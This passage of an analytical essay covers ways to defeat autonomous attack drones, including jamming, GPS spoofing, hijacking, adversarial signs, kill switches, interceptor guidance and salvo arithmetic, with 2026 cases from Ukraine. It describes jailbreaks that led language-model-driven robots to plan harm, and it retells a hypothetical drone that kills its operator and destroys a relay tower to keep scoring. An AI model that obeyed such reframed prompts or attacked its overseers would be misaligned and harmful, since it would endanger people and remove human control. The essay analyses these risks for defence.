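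Fast planning helps most once the weapons are in the air. If one drone detects that a radar has been switched off, a planner that reacts in a second can send the others through the gap in coverage before it closes. A human staff might notice the gap only after the attack was over. Rerouting the drones this quickly requires them either to communicate or to carry the planner, and a defender may be able to interfere with their communications.

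A rogue attacker also has fewer things to check. The Patriot crews needed time to make sure they were not about to kill their own pilots, and they took too little. A computer can speed up that check, but a defender can't responsibly leave it out. A weapon that kills indiscriminately doesn't need the check, so it may be ready to act sooner even if both sides have equally fast computers.

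## Jamming, deceiving and switching off an autonomous weapon

Soft kill avoids much of the time pressure, because radio signals travel at the speed of light. But each method works only on a weapon that depends on the particular thing it interferes with.

### Jamming the control link

A remotely piloted drone usually has one radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another that carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency so the receiver can't pick out the signal. A jammer close to the drone doesn't need much power, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strongly as the commands. If the link hops among 100 frequencies and the jammer has to cover them all, each frequency gets a hundredth of its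 power, which cancels the advantage. Jamming the video is harder, because the noise has to drown out the signal at the pilot's receiver, which may be well behind enemy lines.

The jammer also has to cover the frequency the drone uses. According to RBC-Ukraine, jammers with antennas and noise generators built for other bands can't block a drone link at 3.3 gigahertz, which gives Russia an advantage until Ukraine adapts its equipment. Russia has also moved the video link of its Molniya, a small attack drone, to between 4.1 and 4.5 gigahertz. Ukrinform's *Russian forces begin using Molnia drones* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, as saying that most detectors pick up those frequencies badly or not at all.

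A drone that loses its link does whatever its makers programmed it to do. Many hobby drones hover, land or fly home, but an autonomous weapon can carry on and attack.

### Faking satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very weak when they arrive, and a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out. This jamming leaves a drone without a position. Livingstone (2026) explains in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* that a spoofer instead gives the drone a false position by sending a stronger counterfeit signal that the receiver treats as genuine.

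If false GPS signals shift a northbound drone's calculated position 10 metres further east every second, its autopilot will steer west to correct, and after an hour the drone will be 36 kilometres west of its route. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used false signals to change the altitude of a small helicopter drone in the New Mexico desert. The signals made the drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. Encrypted military signals are much harder to fake, but cheap drones often use civilian ones.

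Spoofing can protect a drone's target by sending the drone somewhere else. In 2026, several Ukrainian drones on their way to refineries and ports in Russia ended up in NATO countries. Livingstone reports that one hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia, and the next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport. A French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, and the Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare for its arrival, according to United24 Media.

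A Lithuanian official said that Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, from three in early 2025 to 36, and that they could fake GPS signals up to 450 kilometres away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) adds that Russia denies interfering with signals in Europe. The RNT Foundation's *Russia attacks NATO with drones* (2026) says that if the spoofing story is untrue, Russia may be using it to cover for attacks made with its own equipment.

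The timing of Ukraine's operations supports the view that most of the drones were Ukrainian and had gone astray. Hallam (2026), in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, reports that more of them crossed into allied territory as Ukraine attacked Russia's Baltic oil facilities more often. It is less clear whether Russia steered them there or only caused them to lose their way. The answer matters for assigning blame, but the drones are equally dangerous to people below in either case. A defender who spoofs a rogue weapon away from a power station has to consider what else it could reach with its remaining fuel.

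### Taking over a drone

Taking over a drone is more precise than jamming or spoofing, because the defender can land it away from people. It is also harder, because the drone has to be set to receive commands, and the defender has to send them in the right format and get past any security. In 2013 the hacker Samy Kamkar published a way to use one drone to hijack others. The attacking drone disconnected popular Parrot drones from their owners and connected to them itself, which was easy because their Wi-Fi had no password.

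A well-designed link accepts a command only if it carries a code calculated from a secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take roughly ten billion billion years, so the defender would have to steal the key or find a mistake in the software. Someone who has captured a weapon can also change the key, which locks out the original owner.

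### Weapons that don't need a link

A fibre-optic drone still has a pilot, but the commands and video travel through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind it, so radio noise has no effect on them. Euromaidan Press' *No radio signal, no way to jam it* reports that the drone Ukrainian manufacturers ranked as their most effective of this kind can wait 48 hours for a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers have also used fibre-optic drones to relay signals to other drones and extend those drones' range to as much as 60 kilometres. However, the cable can snag or break, and the defender can attack the pilot.

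An autonomous weapon removes the pilot too, but it still has to determine its position. It can do this by measuring its own acceleration and rotation and adding up the changes since launch, but small errors grow quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 18 metres after a minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten (half the acceleration error multiplied by the square of the time). A weapon with a camera can reset the position error each time it matches its view of the ground to a stored image.

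Euromaidan Press's *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025) describes a Russian drone with a 14-megapixel camera, a laser for measuring the height of the ground, more than 100 gigabytes of storage and a mobile-phone connection, which defenders could try to cut. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2Us, another type of Russian attack drone, lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, so defenders have no such connection to cut. The V2Us also flew in groups and coordinated using visual markings, so there may be no radio traffic between them to jam either.

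Navigation by camera also has limits. Fog can hide the ground, snow can change how it looks, and open sea has no landmarks. These conditions sometimes help the defender, but the defender cannot count on them when a drone appears.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three people near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reported in The New York Times on 24 August that an onboard AI system had guided it (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The standard Molniya, a simple plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres, needs a pilot and a radio link. The AI version has neither, according to *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

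Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a gas station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that once it was close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

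Investigators who examined this drone and others that had hit the city found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Each recovered drone that officials showed reporters contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The data on the computers wasn't encrypted, and officials said they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code listing the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

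Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the city, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

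How much the drone decided for itself is debatable. People chose the gas station, so the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions, and it wasn't rogue. The missing antenna matters more for defence, because it means there was no control link to jam or take over. Faking satellite signals would also have been little use against a drone that followed landmarks. Defenders could still shoot at it, and Ukrainian forces had shot down another AI-guided Molniya that July.

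The missing antenna also meant that the Russians could not have called the drone off if they had learned that people were sheltering beside the building.

Export controls are unlikely to keep such computers out of reach. Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings showing it was made in March 2025, after the West had restricted such exports.

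### Misleading the machine's cameras and reasoning

A weapon that flies by camera still depends on what the camera sees, which a defender can change. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, placed so that sign-recognition software would read the sign as a different one. The software misread every laboratory image and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

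Whether that would fool a whole vehicle depends on how it combines the readings from different frames. If one correct reading in 20 frames were enough to make it stop, and the errors were independent, it would stop 96% of the time (1 − 0.848²⁰). If it followed the majority of readings, it would almost always drive on.

Eykholt and colleagues also had full access to the software they were attacking, which a defender in a war seldom has. The unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia may give Ukraine that access. If Ukrainian experts can extract the recognition software itself, they can test camouflage and decoy propane tanks on it before putting them at gas stations. Russia could make this much harder by encrypting the next batch.

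Some newer machines can read text as well as recognise objects, which gives a defender another way to mislead them. Luis Burbano and colleagues reported in 2025 on placing printed signs in front of the cameras of AI-driven vehicles and drones, adjusting both the wording and the appearance. The signs misled software for tracking a target from the air in up to about 95% of trials, and led a drone to choose an unsafe landing place in up to about 68%.

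Language models can also go wrong in their reasoning about a task. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests on robots that use such models to plan their actions. The robots refused direct orders such as "hit that person", but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a robot dog picked out crowds as the best places to put an explosive device. Alexander Robey and colleagues automated a similar attack in 2024, using one language model to write prompts and revise them after each refusal. They reported a 100% success rate on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog.

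These results support the general point that clever machines can be easy to fool, but they are less encouraging about stopping a weapon. Barez and Robey made well-behaved robots dangerous, which is how somebody might create a rogue machine. A defender has to make a dangerous machine safe, and needs a way to get the words to it. The Molniya's software looks for propane tanks, and nothing suggests that it would respond to instructions written as a film script.

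Fooling a drone doesn't disarm it, either. If it struck a convincing decoy in an empty field, that would be an excellent result, but camouflaging the real tanks might only lead it to hit something else. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone killed three people when it missed its target, though no one had deceived it. If the software looked for people rather than tanks, a crowd could hide from it only if nearly everyone wore a pattern that fooled it.

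### Stop commands and self-destruct devices

The owner of a weapon has an advantage over other defenders because the owner can build in a way to stop it. A stop command needs a working receiver, the right key and software that carries out the command. A self-destruct device or automatic cut-off can work without a radio signal, for example by triggering after a set time or when the weapon leaves a permitted area.

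Designers who include a stop command have to decide what the weapon should do when it receives no signal. If it carries on, anyone who jams the link also blocks the stop command, including a defender who is trying to help. If it stops, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. An army at war will usually prefer a weapon that carries on, and may leave out the receiver, as Russia apparently did with the AI-guided Molniya. An enemy who stole a shared stop code could also disable every weapon that used it.

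Timers have a longer record in landmines. International rules from 1996 require at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, to disable it if self-destruction fails, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A similar timer would be useful in a drone that might sit on a roof for weeks. It would do little about a drone that reaches its target in ten minutes, because a timer short enough to prevent the attack would also stop the drone from completing its intended missions.

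All of these devices work best on weapons that have only malfunctioned, provided the fault hasn't affected the device too. On the runaway Hellcat of 1956, the radio control system itself failed. Someone who captures a weapon can remove the timer or replace the receiver, and a machine with aims of its own might try to do the same. Barez recommends safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake. That is good advice for a hospital robot, but an armed aircraft whose motor is stopped will still fall with its explosive on board.

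US policy requires some means of stopping an autonomous weapon but doesn't prescribe a particular device. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires such a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions or, if it can't, to break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises it as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. A timer and a stored boundary could satisfy the time and area rule without a radio, but intervening after launch requires some kind of communications link.

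These rules date from January 2023 and are under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

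The same memorandum bars AI companies from disabling models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). An army has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off its systems during a war. But the supplier may be the first to discover that a model is faulty, and under the rule only the military can decide to stop it.

Congress may go further than the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed legislation that would require methods for "intervention or termination", fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and enough monitoring data for controllers to supervise the system. The AI-guided Molniya would need an antenna or a cable to meet those requirements.

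### The drone that attacks whoever can stop it

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

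The story spread widely and was wrongly presented as an account of a real simulation. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes an Air Force spokeswoman who said it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". It is an argument about incentives, much like that of the coffee robot in the 2019 debate, and so is not evidence of how any actual drone has behaved.

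The argument works under particular scoring rules. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator protects three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, and one that kills the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that still earns 100.

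A designer could instead award points only for attacks that the operator has approved. Destroying the tower would then earn the drone nothing, because no more approvals could arrive. But the drone would also stop attacking whenever it received no signal, so an enemy could prevent attacks with a jammer. The drone would also have a new incentive to obtain approval, perhaps by making a harmless site look dangerous on the operator's screen.

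This can happen only if the machine can work out that the operator or the tower is keeping it from scoring points, and can plan around them. Software that only recognises propane tanks can't do that, but a system that plans whole attacks might, and it would have a reason to do so before anyone sent the stop command.

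## Evasion in flight and adaptation between attacks

If defenders can't jam a weapon or order it to stop, they have to hit it, and it may manoeuvre while they try, for example by turning away from an interceptor in the last second of the chase. Whoever builds or controls the weapons can also change the next ones between attacks, so that a defence that worked last month no longer works.

### How an interceptor steers

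Mathematicians treat a chase as a pursuit game, in which one player tries to catch the other and both choose how to steer from moment to moment. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory in the 1950s, and *Differential Game Theory* lists the homicidal chauffeur game among his most famous examples. In this game, a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slow pedestrian who can change direction instantly.

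*On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) reverses the roles, so that the agile pedestrian hunts the clumsy car. A small interceptor drone hunting a jet-powered one is in a similar position. A slower interceptor can't catch a jet from behind, so its best chance is to start in front, where the jet may be unable to turn away sharply enough.

Many homing missiles follow a simple rule known as proportional navigation. It depends on the line of sight, the straight line from the interceptor to the target. If that line keeps pointing in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, which is also how sailors recognise a ship on a collision course. If the line turns, the interceptor is going to miss, so it accelerates sideways to stop the turning:

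sideways acceleration = *N* × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

The designers choose the constant *N*. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) shows that *N* must be greater than 2 for the steering to be stable, and 3 is a common choice. Suppose an interceptor closes on a drone at 130 metres a second and the line of sight turns by 2 degrees (0.035 radians) a second. With *N* at 3, the interceptor accelerates sideways at about 13.6 metres per second squared, or 1.4 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

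The rule has lasted for decades because the interceptor doesn't have to know where the target is going or what kind of aircraft it is. But it works best against a target that flies straight. *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (2010), a companion article by the same three engineers, calculates what happens if the target turns hard and keeps turning. With *N* at 3, the acceleration the interceptor needs rises steadily during the chase and reaches three times the target's own at impact. An interceptor must therefore be able to pull 15 g to be sure of hitting a target that pulls 5 g.

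Designers can reduce this margin by raising *N* to 4, which cuts the peak from three times the target's acceleration to twice but also makes the interceptor respond more strongly to sensor errors. Another version of the rule, which allows for the target's turn, requires only 1.5 times the target's acceleration, and the peak comes at the start of the chase, when there is still time to correct. However, the interceptor then has to measure how hard the target is turning, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that with a poor sensor it could do worse than under the simple rule.

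Every interceptor also has a limit to how sharply it can turn. At low altitude a sharper turn would break it, and at high altitude the air is too thin to turn it more sharply. Palumbo and colleagues note that an interceptor can miss by a long way if its guidance rule requires a sharper turn than it can make just before impact.

### A turn in the last half second

A target that accelerates sideways at 5 g for half a second moves about 6.1 metres off its original path (half of 49 metres per second squared, times 0.5 squared). That is enough to evade an interceptor that has to strike the target, as many cheap interceptor drones do, but not one whose warhead destroys drones within ten metres.

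The interceptor will also turn, but suppose it takes 0.2 seconds to react, leaving 0.3 seconds to manoeuvre. At 15 g it can move 6.6 metres in that time, enough to hit. At 10 g it can move 4.4 metres and misses by 1.7 metres, and at 5 g it misses by nearly four. If the 15 g interceptor takes 0.3 seconds to react instead, it misses by about three metres. In simulations by Palumbo and colleagues, an interceptor that responded almost at once hit nearly as accurately when the target turned hard as when it flew straight, while slower-responding ones missed by more the harder the target turned.

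The 10 g interceptor that reacts in 0.2 seconds misses by a metre or more only if the target starts its turn between about 0.6 and 0.2 seconds before impact. An earlier turn gives the interceptor time to catch up, and a later one doesn't move the target far enough. At a closing speed of 130 metres a second, the interceptor is between about 80 and 25 metres away during that window. The target therefore needs a sensor that detects the interceptor and measures its distance. A cheap attack drone whose only camera points at the ground can't time its turn this way, whatever software it runs.

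Many attack drones can't pull 5 g. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the aircraft's speed, so a drone that flies at 1.5 times its stalling speed can pull at most about 2.25 g. In half a second, that moves it less than three metres off its original path.

### AI pilots in races and air combat

AI can supply good timing and quick reactions. The clearest evidence comes from drone racing, in which pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates. According to *MonoRace*, AI first beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races in 2022, when a system called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three of them. Swift navigated with a stereo camera, and its developers had trained it with help from a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room.

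In April 2025 an AI using one cheap camera won a drone racing contest in Abu Dhabi, held by two racing leagues with a prize pool of $1 million. *MonoRace* (2026) notes that human pilots competed on the same dates and in the same space. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), this was the first champion-level victory by an autonomous drone in a competition that its developers didn't run. *On Your Own* (2025) lists reliable position estimates at extreme speed among the open questions, along with races that mix several human and robot pilots.

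AI has also done well in simulated air combat. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The AI received its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no fighter's sensors can provide in real combat. In 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced the flights in 2024 but didn't say which side had won.

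These results show that software can fly an aircraft close to its physical limits. They are weaker evidence that it can escape an interceptor, because racing gates don't pursue the aircraft.

### Trained evaders against trained pursuers

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated quadcopters against each other. One carried a net and earned rewards for catching the other, which lost rewards when caught. They were equally fast and agile, and each knew the other's exact position and velocity. Training took about 95 minutes on a single computer and covered roughly 230 days of simulated flight.

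The researchers then ran 10,000 chases of up to ten seconds for each combination of pursuer and target. They compared the trained pursuer with one that used proportional navigation adapted for quadcopters. The large arena was 40 metres long and wide, and the small one was 8 metres. The table gives the share of chases that ended in a catch.

| Pursuer | Hovering target | Target that follows a simple avoidance rule | Trained target |
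|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional navigation, large arena | 98% | 69% | 49% |
| Trained, large arena | 21% | 34% | 67% |
| Proportional navigation, small arena | 97% | 20% | 38% |
| Trained, small arena | 91% | 72% | 79% |

In training, the target drone learned to dive, climb, turn sharply, and stop suddenly before a feint. Proportional navigation caught almost every hovering drone but at most half of the trained ones.

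But the arena results overstate how well the target dodged, because the pursuer's navigation rule doesn't account for walls. In the small arena, the pursuer hit the ground or flew out of bounds in 60% of its chases of the trained target. In the large arena it did so in 27%, and the target stayed free for the full ten seconds in only 20%. An interceptor over open country has no walls to avoid, though it can still hit the ground.

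Training the pursuer as well restored much of its lost performance. The pursuer learned to anticipate feints and to use the back of the net to catch a target that had slipped behind it. With equal aircraft and training, it won most of the time in both arenas. This supports the optimists, because it means that skilled evasion does not necessarily defeat a trained interceptor.

In the large arena, though, the trained pursuer caught only 21% of drones that simply hovered. Its opponent in training had always tried to escape, so Gavin and colleagues think it never learned how to deal with one that stayed still. A defence trained only against the most skilled evaders could therefore fail to stop a faulty drone.

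During training, each side also did well for a while until the other learned to counter it, and the researchers warn that a pursuer trained only against the latest opponent tends to lose the ability to beat earlier ones. To address this, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, kept copies of old opponents and trained each new controller against all of them, with extra practice against the ones it did worst against. Each method's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader against opponents from the other methods. The new method scored 59% on average, compared with 27% for training against only the latest opponent.

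The researchers then flew the controllers on two real drones, each weighing about 40 grams. The best pursuer caught all 10 targets that hovered or flew in circles, and 10 of the 13 that had learned to evade. The evader trained by the same method escaped in 8 of 16 flights. The best pursuer caught it in all five of their flights, so all eight escapes came in the 11 flights against other pursuers. A human pilot steered the pursuer with simple speed commands in three of those 11, and the pursuer had a low speed limit in two.

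These flights were very different from air defence. A motion-capture system gave both drones their positions, and the pursuer made a catch by coming within 15 centimetres of its target. The fastest pursuer reached 4.9 metres a second, about a tenth of the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues withheld the target's velocity from the pursuer in simulation, it caught fewer targets. They cite earlier work in which a drone used its own sensors to net a target flying at 5 metres a second, but that target never accelerated at more than half a g.

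### Limits that skill can't remove

Drones in the current wars already use simple forms of some of these methods. Ukrainian units have reported Russian reconnaissance drones with rear-facing cameras that trigger a turn when an interceptor approaches. In December 2025 they also reported shooting down a Shahed that carried an air-to-air missile, apparently meant for the helicopters and aircraft that hunt these drones. It makes little sense to fire such a missile at an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars. In 2026 Russia gained far more from making its drones fly faster and higher than from making them dodge.

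However skilfully a drone evades, its energy limits how much it can manoeuvre. In a 5 g turn, the drag from producing lift is 25 times as great as in level flight at the same speed, so the drone slows down or burns more fuel. A drone that weaves all the way to its target doesn't need to detect interceptors, but it can't reach as far. If its range is 1,000 kilometres and it zigzags at 30 degrees either side of its course, it reaches only about 870 kilometres. The interceptor also loses speed when it turns, and a missile whose motor has burned out can't regain it.

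Speed also widens turns. A drone flying at 50 metres a second with a sideways acceleration of 2 g has a turning radius of about 130 metres. At 140 metres a second, the same acceleration gives a radius of 1,000 metres. Jet-powered drones are therefore harder to catch but worse at dodging an interceptor already in front of them.

A drone cannot dodge a laser beam either. The beam crosses two kilometres in about seven millionths of a second, during which a drone flying at 140 metres a second moves about a millimetre. But a laser has to heat the same spot for some time to burn through it, so a drone might survive by rolling, which spreads the heat, or by flying behind a building.

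An attacking drone is also handicapped by having to reach its target, which the simulated evaders didn't have to do. Each detour gives the defenders more time for another shot. Close to a power station, the defenders also know where the drone is going, and it has to stop dodging long enough to hit something.

### The moves of 2026

An attacker can gain more by changing the next drone than by improving how the current one dodges. An adaptation cycle is the time one side takes to notice that the other's method works, find an answer and field enough of it to matter. Russia and Ukraine adapted to each other's methods several times in 2026.

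*As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. Ukraine had tried out interceptor drones in combat in 2025, and they were now arriving in large numbers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week that month, then noticeably fewer in the following weeks.

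Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. By 28 September, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was shooting down an average of 57% of the jet-powered drones in large attacks.

Two days later, the air force reported stopping 84% of them. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) shows that this figure covers only one 12-hour daytime attack, in which Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026) reports a similar rate for the daytime attack of 1 October, when Russia sent only 97 drones of all types. An aviation expert quoted in NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82%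 of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) gave a similar figure for 7 October. Ukraine was improving, but more slowly than its best days suggested, with an average of 66% for the whole of October.

Much of the delay was in production. On 29 September, more than three months after Russia began sending hundreds of the jets a month, Zelenskyy announced the first prototypes of weapons designed specifically to counter them. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said combat units were already testing new interceptors and the remaining challenge "lies in mass manufacturing". He expected the interceptors to be ready for the hardest part of the winter. Ukraine raised its interception rate to about 80% by early December, but it relied heavily on F-16s, which it already had and could not easily replace.

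Ukraine needed American satellite services as well as the new interceptors. *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026) reports that restrictions on those services exposed how much Kyiv depends on US technology. *ISW проаналізував, як змінився показник ЗСУ з перехоплення реактивних дронів* (Карп’як) reports the Institute for the Study of War's finding that the share of jet-powered drones intercepted slipped from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, when Starshield, a satellite network for government users, was unreliable. Both figures are higher than the monthly average, probably because the institute counted differently. The three-point drop could also have other causes.

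Russia changed its tactics as well as its drones' engines. Of the 130 drones it launched overnight on 7 October, 46 were jet-powered. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Fewer targets, more waves* that, according to the institute's analysis, jet drones get through more reliably and so partly free Russia to concentrate its missiles. The institute expected the same pattern in Russia's winter campaign against Ukraine's energy supply.

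The delay let many more jets through. If Ukraine had stopped September's jets at the 89% rate it achieved against conventional Shaheds in October, about 300 would have got through instead of about 1,200.

### If an attacker adapted in days

An AI might let the attacker adapt faster by designing changes, testing them in simulation and studying the results of each attack. The benefit would depend on how fast the defenders adapt.

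The share of drones that gets through depends on how quickly the defenders adapt compared with the attacker. Suppose that 40% of a new type of drone gets through until the defenders find an answer, and 10% after that. If the attacker introduces a new type every 180 days and the defenders need 90 days to answer each one, 25% get through on average. If the attacker cuts its cycle to 90 days, each answer arrives just as the next type appears, and the average rises to 40%. Cutting the cycle to ten days would not raise the average further, and if the defenders could then answer in five days, it would fall back to 25%.

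Hardware takes longer to change than software or tactics. A computer can train a new flight controller in 95 minutes, and an attacker could load it onto drones that are already waiting. Routes, launch times and the mix of weapons can also change within days. A new engine takes longer because factories have to build thousands of them. Russia's move to jets was a hardware change, and so was most of Ukraine's response, so better software alone would not have reduced either side's delay to days.

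The attacker also has to find out whether a new version works better than the old one. If the true interception rates are 57% and 66%, it needs to launch about 450 of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. That would take about a week at the pace Russia launched jets in October. If the rates are instead 60% and 90%, about 30 of each are enough, or half a day's launches.

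Even that assumes the attacker learns what happened to each drone. A drone with no radio link can't send back data on how it was lost, so the attacker would have to rely on satellites, spies or news reports. The defenders have an advantage here, though only after the first attack, because they can see what they hit and examine the wreckage, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia.

Simulation reduces the attacker's need to learn from real attacks. An AI could privately develop several new methods, test them against a model of the defences, and release a new one each time defenders countered the last. The model would have to be accurate, however, and Gavin and colleagues found that controllers trained in simulation remain sensitive to small differences in a real drone's weight and motors. Defenders can also train in simulation against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but building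 and deploying a countermeasure to every imagined attack would be very expensive.

Defenders also can't drop an old defence when a new threat appears. Conventional drone attacks on Ukraine had picked up again by October, while its forces were still learning to stop the jets. If Ukraine had moved all its crews and money to stopping jets, it would have been less able to stop conventional drones, just as the trained pursuer could catch an acrobatic drone but not a hovering one.

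## Large numbers, cost and beam weapons

Even slow drones that fly straight may get through a defence by saturation, where the attacker sends more of them than the defence can engage in time. Large numbers can also defeat a defence over weeks by using up its missiles, even if it shoots down nearly every drone.

### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a simple model of battles between warships armed with missiles. Guns wear ships down gradually, but missiles arrive in bursts, or salvos. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculates the losses from one salvo like this:

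units lost = (shots that would hit − shots the defence can stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one unit

The answer can't be less than zero or more than the number of units. Shots that would have missed anyway don't count. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains that jamming and decoys increase the number of shots the defence can stop. Hughes counts ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because sinking one takes roughly two to four times as many hits.

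The same equation applies to drones attacking an electricity grid. Suppose a country has ten substations, four hits disable each one, and the defenders can stop 20 drones in a single attack.

| Accurate drones in one attack | Drones that get through | Substations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 48 | 28 | 7 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 |

Doubling the attack from 24 drones to 48 cuts the interception rate from 83% to 42%, although every gun and missile works as well as before. Seven times as many drones get through, compared with twice as many if the defence stopped a fixed share. A good record against small attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a large one.

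The example favours the attacker by assuming that the drones that get through hit the right places. If the four drones that got through in the smaller attack each hit a different substation, all ten substations would keep working.

Hughes found that numbers were the most consistently valuable quality a fleet could have. If one fleet has twice as many ships as another, the smaller fleet can match it only if each of its ships fires twice as many accurate missiles, stops twice as many and survives twice as many hits. Suppose 20 ships each fire two missiles, stop one and can take two hits, while ten better ships each fire four, stop two and can take four. Each side then loses half its ships. If the better ships could stop only one missile each, the smaller fleet would lose three-quarters of its ships while the larger fleet still lost half. So a few excellent machines can replace many ordinary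 ones only if they are better in several ways.

The model is a poor way to predict a particular battle, and Hughes didn't intend it for that. He cites a thesis in which T. R. Beall found that simple equations could reproduce historical naval battles, but only with inputs observed in the battles themselves, such as the share of shots that hit and when each ship opened fire. Without those inputs, a more detailed model did no better.

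### When Lanchester's square law applies

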